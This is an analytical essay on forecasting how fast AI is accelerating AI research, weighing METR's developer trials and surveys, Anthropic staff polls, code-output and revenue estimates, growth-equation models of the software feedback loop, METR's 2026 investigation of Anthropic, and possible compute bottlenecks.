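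An outside reanalysis offers some support for METR's view. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help, and the tasks they held back probably had larger gains. Still, a 12% speed-up is far below 2x. The developer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25%, which is probably too high because it is the largest of many noisy estimates.

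Newer ways of working make such trials harder to run. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once. If a developer does other work while an agent runs for an hour, it is unclear how much of that hour to count as time spent on the agent's task. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and trials that give everyone the same fixed tasks.

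The trials also tested open-source volunteers, while the forecast is about engineers at a leading AI company, who may use unreleased models and far more computing power. But like the developers whom AI slowed down in the first trial, these engineers work in large codebases they know well.

### What workers report

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can reach people inside AI companies, but they measure what people believe. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR asked respondents separately about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful their work had become).

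The median answer for speed was 3x. METR asked about value in three ways and got medians between 1.4x and 2x. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, which is a large speed-up on a task the project hardly needed.

Value is the better input for a forecast of AC, since a company won't replace its engineers just because AI speeds up work it didn't need. The choice has a large effect on the date. With Kokotajlo's other medians, lowering the present uplift from 3x to 1.4x moves AC from December 2027 to December 2028.

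METR doubts that even the answers about value are accurate. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and many of the other participants came from its staff's networks. Its own employees, who know that developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed-up by about 40 percentage points, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who reported at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

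The median participant, however, said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employers, not workers, receive most of the value of the work.

The survey also asked about other years, and the median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. Uplift minus 1 rose from 0.3 to 1 in the first year, doubling about every seven months, but respondents expected it to rise only to 1.5 in the second, doubling about every 20 months. The three-parameter model gives AC in early 2029 at the first rate and in 2033 at the second. Respondents may be bad at imagining exponential growth, but the people who report a large speed-up today do not, on the whole, expect the trend the model assumes.

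Kokotajlo's doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. In September 2025, the median uplift with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.25x among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In spring 2026, a Slack poll of 130 people about Mythos Preview gave a geometric mean of 4x. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months.

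Lifland and colleagues thought this was too fast, because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-run trend on Anthropic's internal capability index. They replaced its release date with the date when the trend would have reached the same score, which raised the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, out of respect for other researchers who sensed that growth was slower.

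The forecasters think staff probably exaggerate in their self-reports, but argue that a steady exaggeration would not affect the growth rate. This holds if people always inflate uplift minus 1 by the same factor. However, the calculated doubling time is very sensitive to the first survey, where uplift minus 1 was small. If the true uplift in September 2025 was 1.5x, the corrected doubling time is almost five months, and if it was 1.1x, about two and a half months. The two surveys also asked different groups and reported different kinds of average, so part of the change may have nothing to do with AI.

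Anthropic's surveys for the two models in between, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR's (2026) review of the company's February 2026 risk report found that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of the survey.

Later polls gave much higher numbers. In October 2026, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. At 12x, AC would be less than one doubling away, and would arrive by about February 2027 if each doubling took five months.

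METR saw these polls during an eleven-week investigation at the company and gave them very little weight. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace, but that figure measures progress in AI, not the speed of coding. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assists them and contributes little entirely on its own, which is hard to reconcile with being most of the way to an AC.

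Outsiders have little to check such numbers against. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR suggests that asking managers instead of individual workers might help, because managers decide whether AI is worth paying for and have more reason to compare its cost with what the team produces.

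### Estimating uplift from code

Code output can be measured without relying on anyone's memory. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its products and research systems in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate how much more research each person gets done. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

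His simplest model treats research as a combination of coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

Researcher uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the rest of their work, eight times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa found that this figure barely depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, staying between 2.75x and 2.91x. If extra code is a poor substitute, people will spend less time coding once it becomes fast, so producing eight times as much code requires a very large speed-up, whereas if it is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding and need a smaller one.

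Kwa's method therefore leaves open the speed-up of coding itself, which the three-parameter model needs. This speed-up is 23x in the first case and 4.8x in the second. A value of 4.8x would bring AC to August 2027 with Kokotajlo's other medians, while 23x would mean that uplift had already passed his threshold.

The most likely explanation is that much of the new code is worth less than the old. AI tends to write more lines for the same function. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy, which is Kwa's central estimate, the real increase in output is 4.4-fold.

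People also write programs they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for following long agent runs and redoing all of a project's statistics for one check. When he assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, researcher uplift fell to between 2.3x and 2.7x. Adding the correction for wordiness lowered it to about 2x. His overall guess was 2.5x.

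Code output gives a separate estimate of the doubling time. Output was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If these figures are used as a proxy for uplift, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 was less than two months at first and then five and a half months, close to Kokotajlo's figure. The second doubling time would be shorter if Anthropic's last figure covers only the early part of the quarter. In both the output data and the surveys, most of the rapid growth came in the quarter when staff began using Mythos Preview, so the fast estimates from both sources depend heavily on a single model.

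Anthropic could estimate its coding speed-up more precisely by measuring how much time its researchers now spend coding. If they spend as much as before, the eightfold increase in output implies an eightfold speed-up, less whatever part of the increase is wordy or unnecessary code. If they spend much less, the speed-up is larger.

### Revenue

The AI Futures Project's revenue method starts from the idea that customers pay more for AI that can do more. It relates the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters guess how much revenue that company would have when it reaches AC, and the relationship converts their guess into an ECI score:

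ECI at AC = ECI today + 15 × log₁₀(revenue at AC / revenue today)

In August 2026 the project put the ECI at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. At that rate, AC arrives in August 2027, at an ECI of 176, if an AC company earns ten times as much as today's leader, and in August 2028, at 191, if it earns a hundred times as much. Getting the revenue threshold wrong by a factor of three moves the date by about six months, so even a large error in the guess has a fairly small effect on the forecast.

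It tolerates them only because revenue has grown so quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about tenfold a year for several years, and no company can keep that up for long, because customers have limited money to spend. The forecasters expected a slowdown soon and used five- to sevenfold a year as their median for current growth. Revenue would reach a hundred times today's level in August 2028 at tenfold annual growth and in March 2029 at sixfold.

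Revenue can also rise without any gain in capability. A company that uses 30% of its computing power to serve customers could raise the share to 60% and, if demand is strong enough, double its sales with the same models. In the formula, that doubling corresponds to a gain of 4.5 ECI points, or almost four months of progress. Higher profit margins have a similar effect, as the forecasters acknowledge. Slow adoption does too, because businesses may take years to start paying for something AI could already do.

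Capability can rise without revenue, too. The models behind the October polls at Anthropic were unreleased, and a company might use an AC for its own research for months before selling it. Revenue would then indicate AC too late. The AI Futures Project tries to allow for such effects when it chooses a growth rate and threshold, so the resulting date depends partly on the forecasters' judgement.

### Anthropic's automation index

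The Anthropic R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that at AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

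Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how one instance of Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

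Claude therefore rated its own contribution. Using a second model as the judge avoids some errors, but both models may share a tendency to overrate or underrate AI's part in the work. Written records may also underrepresent decisions that people make in conversation or in their heads, which are probably harder to automate. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its main metrics, and they could compare a sample of Claude's ratings with human ones.

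Two values don't determine the shape of the curve, so the table shows three extrapolations of the rise from February to August, each taking February's value as 1%.

| Assumed growth | Share Claude leads reaches 90% |
|---|---|
| Same number of percentage points each month | Late 2027 |
| S-shaped curve, slowing as it nears 100% | Early 2027 |
| Same percentage growth each month | October 2026 |

The fastest of these is implausible, since a share can't keep growing exponentially as it nears 100%, and the work that Claude does not yet lead is probably harder to automate. The S-shaped curve is common when a new technology spreads, but using it still requires assuming that the remaining tasks will be automated at a predictable rate.

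Reaching 90% on the index would not amount to an AC, because at AL4 a person still supervises and the company might be unable to do without that person. Coding without engineers is closer to AL5, but the AL5 share has stayed at zero, so forecasters have no trend to extend.

The index doesn't translate directly into uplift either. If Claude saved all the human time on the 26% of work it leads and AI had no effect on the rest, people would get through their work 1.35 times as fast. Supervision takes some time, which lowers the figure, but AI also helps with tasks it does not lead, which raises it. For AI to speed people up 20-fold, the total time they spend on the same work, including giving instructions and checking results, must fall by 95%.

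## When AI speeds up AI research

In Kokotajlo's extrapolation of coding uplift, AI's contribution doubles at a steady rate. That rate may change because AI research, unusually, produces one of its own tools. Researchers who use AI to work faster finish the next model sooner, and that model makes them faster still. Forecasters call this the software feedback loop. It works through better algorithms and needs no extra chips beyond any that experiments require. A strong loop could lead to AGI soon after AI becomes useful to researchers, while progress under a weak one would depend mainly on the growth of computing power.

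### The growth equation

Forecasters usually model the loop with an equation that economists use for invention in general:

Growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

S is software quality, meaning how much a given amount of computing power can achieve. L is research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra labour helps, and is normally below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for the same computers. β sets how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better.

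If the research staff stays the same size, progress slows as S grows, because S^(−β) shrinks. To keep a constant pace, a company must keep adding labour so that L^λ rises as fast as S^β. S then doubles r = λ/β times for each doubling of labour.

Now suppose AI does all the research. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to S and the equation becomes:

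Growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and every improvement makes the next one come sooner. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 1.2 and each doubling of S raises the growth rate by 7%. If β is 0.75 instead, r falls to 0.8 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 10%. Progress would slow even more without the additional AI labour, but that labour doesn't fully offset the rising difficulty.

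The table shows how long ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, would take if λ stays at 0.6 and the first doubling takes four months.

| r | How long each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 87% longer | 197 years |
| 0.8 | 11% longer | 5.6 years |
| 1 | The same | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 2.5 years |
| 3.6 | 26% shorter | 1.2 years |

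The outcome changes only gradually as r passes 1. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 shortens the time to a thousandfold gain by about three years, whereas progress fizzles out at the low end of the range for r and explodes at the high end.

Published estimates of r don't settle whether it is above or below 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, assumed a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Epoch AI measured an r of about 1.4 for computer vision, which is one of the better measurements, but language models may differ. Lifland and colleagues report that a toy model by Davidson now gives superintelligence in about a year if a "software-only singularity" happens. That result assumes r stays above 1, so it isn't evidence that r will.

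The threshold of 1 also applies only if labour grows in proportion to software quality. While AI only assists people, a doubling of S might raise research labour by, say, 40%, and the loop would then accelerate only if r were above about 2. But better software makes AI researchers more skilled as well as more numerous, and companies keep buying chips to run them on, both of which make acceleration more likely.

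For the same reason, a period of faster progress does not prove that r is above 1. Suppose AI assistance quadruples research labour overnight and then stops improving. With λ = 0.6, progress immediately becomes 2.3 times as fast, whatever the value of β. If β is 0.75, progress has slowed to its old pace by the time the software is three times as good. To tell a lasting acceleration from a temporary one, forecasters need to know both how fast improvements are coming now and whether they are getting harder to find.

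### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. They also looked for bottlenecks that might stop it. METR published the results on 5 November.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reproduces much of METR's text. RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, and figures for training compute in many research areas. It also saw headcounts, counts of merged code, spending on AI agents and staff surveys by team. Its researchers held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too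 sensitive.

In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could delete any non-public information from the published version of METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic made extensive deletions, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on deleted material.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the deletions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster too, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

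The hidden case may be stronger than the public one, as some readers have inferred from the deletions, but METR's own account is more cautious. According to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of the deleted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In this case, it relied on Anthropic's researchers for much of the data and some of the analysis.

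### How METR measured the pace

The main public estimate comes from METR, which compared how fast Anthropic's internal capability index, the AECI, rose before and after October 2025. METR estimated that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Thomas illustrates the calculation in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* with an index that used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 30, which means its pace has doubled. At 1.9 times the old pace, one year brings Anthropic almost as much progress as two years did before.

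An estimate of this kind is sensitive to when the fast period is assumed to begin. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it calculated that its index had been rising 1.86 times as fast as before if the fast period began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later. Both figures also depended on Mythos alone, which was almost six points above the earlier trend. Claude Opus 4.7, the next public model, was only one point above it.

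METR had more data, including results from three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October (The Indian Express). Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had reported an acceleration of 1.7x, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models. With several models above the old trend, a single unusual one is much less likely to explain the result.

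The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't cover every source of error. Thomas notes that the estimate varies more widely when METR changes its method. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. Most METR staff on the project share that view, but some disagree.

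METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is. If a normal rate would have been 20% higher, the acceleration is 1.6x instead of 1.9x. The index also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how quickly the models are improving in general. However, some growth rates inside Anthropic have risen further in recent months, and METR found that growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

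### How much of it comes from AI

In the spring, Todd concluded that AI assistance probably could not explain the jump to Mythos. He thought staff had overestimated how much AI helped them, and that extra computing power was another possible explanation. Staff were divided about the model's abilities. Of 18 researchers in an internal survey, one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. None had thought this possible with Opus 4.6.

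METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which rules out the simplest form of the compute explanation. This makes the acceleration more surprising. METR points out that, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, some other input must have grown remarkably for total progress to speed up so much. That input is L in the growth equation.

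METR attributes "perhaps ≈80%" of the present acceleration to AI, and the rest could come from other changes in how Anthropic does research. AI's share was probably smaller in late 2025, when METR thinks other causes played a large role. Based on earlier tests, Epoch AI similarly linked the previous acceleration in AI capabilities to the introduction of reasoning models, which people devised without much help from AI.

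If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9. Eighty per cent of that is about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

This figure differs from the 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 document, which measured the whole acceleration. The table shows how the AI-attributable figure changes with both inputs. METR is more confident that AI causes more than half of the acceleration than that it causes 80%, so the middle column is roughly its lower limit.

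| Total pace compared with before | If AI causes 50% of the increase | If AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x |
| 1.5x | 1.25x | 1.4x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x |
| 2.8x | 1.9x | 2.44x |
| 3x | 2x | 2.6x |

The 80% share is the weakest number in the calculation. METR could measure the growth of the index, but to estimate AI's contribution it had to judge how quickly Anthropic would have progressed without AI, and readers cannot see most of what it based that judgement on.

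### Why progress speeds up less than staff do

A 1.7-fold acceleration of progress requires far more than a 1.7-fold increase in staff productivity. Part of the progress comes from training compute, which does not grow faster when researchers become more productive. Also, because λ is below 1, doubling research labour less than doubles the pace of algorithmic progress.

Suppose training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. Progress at 1.7 times that pace means growth of 15^1.7, or about 100x a year. If compute still grows only 5x, algorithmic efficiency must grow 20x, which on a logarithmic scale is 2.7 times as fast as 3x. With λ = 0.6, researchers would have to become 5.3 times as productive. If algorithmic efficiency was already growing 10x a year, they would have to become only 3.7 times as productive, because algorithms account for more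 of the total growth. If researchers became just 1.7 times as productive, overall progress would speed up by only 1.15x in the first case and 1.22x in the second.

The same calculation can convert estimates of how much AI helps researchers into estimates of how much faster AI should be improving.

| Estimate of how much AI speeds up research labour | Labour | Pace of progress, if efficiency grew 3x a year before | Pace of progress, if it grew 10x |
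|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's best guess, April 2026 | 1.55x | 1.12x | 1.18x |
| Kwa, from code output in the second quarter of 2026 | 2.5x | 1.3x | 1.43x |
| Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 4x | 1.5x | 1.76x |
| Anthropic staff on the newest internal model, October 2026 | 12x | 2.4x | 3x |

The calculation is crude, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a similar figure for the third row. Its best guess is that a fourfold speed-up in labour would make progress 1.75 times as fast.

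METR's central figure of 1.7x therefore implies that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about four or five times as productive. That is far below the staff's own estimate of 12x but well above Kwa's estimate for the spring, though newer models could account for the difference from Kwa's. If the polls were accurate, progress should have been faster than METR measured, which supports METR's decision to give the polls little weight.

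The figure also surprised people who study the question closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to thezvi. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x or more by November at less than 4%. Forecasters can conclude that their models were wrong, as Lifland and colleagues largely did, or put more weight on the possibility that METR's estimate is too high. Because so much of the evidence was deleted, outsiders have less information for making that choice than they would with an ordinary study.

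### What Anthropic says

Anthropic's published estimates are lower than METR's, but the difference is smaller than it looks. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. An AI-attributable speed-up of 1.7x is consistent with that statement. The document published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x.

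METR nevertheless criticised the August report in a separate review of its section on automated research, published on the same day as the larger investigation. After also reading a private version, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL). In May, METR had objected that Anthropic's argument in the February edition overlooked the chance that AI might substantially accelerate research before it could do all of the work. The later investigation supported this objection, since Anthropic's researchers told METR that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting them.

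The difference between 1.7x and 2x matters to Anthropic because it treats a doubling of the pace as a "dramatic acceleration" in its policy on the risks of automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. At METR's central estimates, total progress is close to 2x as fast as before, but the speedup due to AI alone is smaller. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast as before for AI alone to double the pace, and 2.25x is within METR's interval.

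McCandlish writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He agrees that AI is speeding up research but finds it hard to say by how much. He also cites METR's conclusions that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and that development could speed up further by default. Anthropic has promised its own analysis, including where it stands on its policy.

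### The public index and real work

Public models show much less acceleration. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed close to its earlier trend. If it had risen 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 on, Astra would have scored about 177 instead of 166.

METR's investigation explains part of this gap. Based on public models alone, thezvi writes, one can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models make that position much harder to defend for Anthropic, but they don't show whether the rest of the industry has sped up. Astra is an OpenAI model, METR studied only Anthropic, and the two indexes use different tests. Anthropic might also be catching up with methods its rivals already had, which would raise its pace without advancing the frontier. If the speed-up is real and widespread, public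 models should start to beat the old trend once companies release their current internal models.

Naam's comparison with real work is harder to answer. He finds a widening gap between benchmark results and the tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google. This evidence concerns L in the growth equation. If the index rises quickly but agents improve slowly at actual research, each doubling of software quality adds less than a doubling of labour, and r has to be well above 1 for the loop to accelerate. METR's main measurement can't refute this, because it uses an index of well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer ones.

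Still, Naam's data weaken METR's estimate of the present speed-up less than they weaken forecasts that extend it. The data cover what agents can complete on their own, whereas Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. An agent that fails at an eight-hour project can still write the code and run the experiment while a person makes the difficult decisions. Milestones such as a Superhuman AI Researcher require agents to replace that person, which they can't do until they are reliable on long, messy tasks.

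The two sets of evidence also come from different companies. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company has not published comparable figures. METR saw internal Anthropic documents on autonomous research and reports "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", but does not say publicly what those signs are.

### Whether the faster pace will last

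A forecast depends more on whether the pace holds than on whether it is now 1.7x or 1.9x. If a milestone was three years away in November 2026 at the pace of 2024 and 2025, the date it is reached depends on how the pace changes from then on.

| Pace after November 2026, starting from 1.9x | Milestone arrives |
|---|---|
| Returns to the old pace immediately | November 2029 |
| Falls evenly to the old pace over a year | May 2029 |
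| Stays at 1.9x | June 2028 |
| Doubles every year | End of November 2027 |

A temporary boost barely changes the forecast, but continued acceleration brings it forward by two years. We would expect the second row if r were low and AI's contribution stopped growing. The last row assumes that the past year's near-doubling continues, which would require either a high r or AI taking over much more of the work.

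METR's evidence on this point is indirect. It has seen no strong diminishing returns so far, and nothing in algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It infers a significant risk of even faster acceleration from this, but does not publish an estimate of r. Its view of the bottlenecks has changed several times as new data came in, and it says it is not confident in the current one.

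A faster pace can also bring a forecast forward by showing that AI is already more capable than the forecaster thought. In April, the Redwood Research post put the median for an Automated Coder four years away. If its author came to believe that AI really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, the median would fall to about 1.3 years. Faster progress explains only part of that change, since four years of work done 1.75 times as fast still takes 2.3 years. The median falls by another year because models that help that much must already be close to doing the work themselves.

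## What could slow progress before AGI

Faster AI progress lasts only if no slow step holds back the rest of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses five inputs that could become bottlenecks: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, compute for training, and data. A shortage of any of them reduces how much one improvement in AI contributes to the next.

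We can compare the effects on a milestone that was three years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025, assuming that training compute grew 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x a year during those years.

### Uneven speed-up

Suppose AI makes 80% of research work 20 times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 24, 4 for the accelerated work and 20 for the rest, so it finishes about 4.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up could never exceed 5x. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

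The table shows how it affects the date. The last column uses the growth equation from the previous section with λ = 0.6 and assumes that training compute keeps growing at the same rate.

| Share of work that AI makes 20 times as fast | Speed-up of the whole | Limit if AI took no time | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9x | 2x | 2.5 years |
| 80% | 4.2x | 5x | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 10x | 20x | 1.3 years |
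| 100% | 20x | None | 1 year |

Leaving a fifth of the work to people therefore costs about eleven months compared with speeding up all of it.

This calculation is too pessimistic if researchers can change how they work. With cheap code, they might test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, two kinds of work must stay in fixed proportion, and the higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives the largest possible gain when AI can do a share α of the tasks, has unlimited computing power for them, and σ is below 1:

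Maximum gain = 1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

If AI can do 80% of the tasks, the limit is 5x at σ = 0, as in the simple calculation, but 25x at σ = 0.5.

Anthropic's code output is some evidence that σ is well above zero. Kwa points out that if coding took half of researchers' time and had to stay in proportion to their other work, code output could at most double. It rose 4.4-fold, even after he corrected for wordier code. He argues that σ between coding and other work is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean AI speeds up coding more than 23-fold and Anthropic's staff now spend less than 17% of their time on it. His estimate assumes they write extra code only when it is worth their time. If they write some of it because AI has made coding more fun, σ could be lower.

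### Compute for experiments

AI researchers may have plenty of ideas and too few chips to test them on. How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model it with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Research input = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

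K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, both measured here relative to today. γ is the weight of compute, and σ now describes how easily labour can replace compute. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes:

Research input = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If K stays at 1, ten times as much labour raises research input to 1.8, a hundred times as much to 1.98, and unlimited labour to 2. Running the AI researchers also takes chips. If the company used half of its experimental compute to run them, K would fall to 0.5 and even unlimited labour would bring no gain.

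The next table uses equal weights and assumes that algorithms improve in proportion to research input. The ceiling rises as companies buy more chips, but the old trend already includes that growth.

| σ | Research input with 20 times the labour | With unlimited labour | Time to the milestone with 20 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1x | 1x | 3 years |
| 0.5 | 1.9x | 2x | 2.2 years |
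| 1 | 4.5x | No limit | 1.2 years |
| 2.58 | 8.2x | No limit | 0.8 years |

σ also changes what the feedback loop needs in order to accelerate without more chips. If σ is above 1, the condition is the one from the previous section, r above 1. At σ = 1 with equal weights, r must exceed 2, because only half of the research input benefits from better software. Below 1, the loop can accelerate indefinitely only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since a human staff of constant size would then be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

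To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If compute can replace people, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee, and the size of the response gives σ. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that compute and people replace each other easily.

They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. An experiment at close to full scale needs more compute as frontier models grow, so its price rose even while chips got cheaper. With this change, the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

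The data cannot show which version is right. They cover 27 company-years, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The paper had no yearly figures for research compute, so it took the ratio from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This assumption means that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changes in the data, and the paper warns that this could make its second estimate badly wrong.

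People who expect a fast loop reply that better researchers need fewer full-scale experiments, because they can choose experiments more carefully and test ideas on small models. If a company can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same chips. Human researchers already do this, so it changes the outcome only if AI does it better than they do. In the equal-weights example, AI that made each experiment worth four of today's would raise the ceiling from 2x to 8x.

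METR's investigation of Anthropic allows a rough check of the 2x ceiling. Its central estimates imply that AI speeds up total progress 1.7-fold, so algorithms must be improving about 2.7 times as fast as they would without AI, which is already above the ceiling. If METR is right, either labour replaces compute more easily than in the example, or AI is making experiments more useful. But METR could not rule out a total acceleration of 1.3x with only half of it due to AI. In that case, algorithms are improving 1.4 times as fast as they would without AI, well below the ceiling.

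METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic within a year, but this does not rule out one that would slow it. METR adds that "we may be missing important bottlenecks", according to thezvi.

### Waiting for training runs

A better algorithm speeds up research only after a company has trained a model with it. The AI Futures Project left this delay out of its model until August 2026, and adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also allowed for unforeseen delays by setting a minimum of six months between an Automated Coder (AC) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in a quarter of his simulations.

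Such a minimum matters only if the loop is strong. In the previous section's example with r = 3.6, ten doublings of software quality take 1.2 years. If training and testing make every doubling take at least two months, the ten take 1.9 years. With r = 1.2, the shortest doubling takes 2.1 months, so the minimum has no effect.

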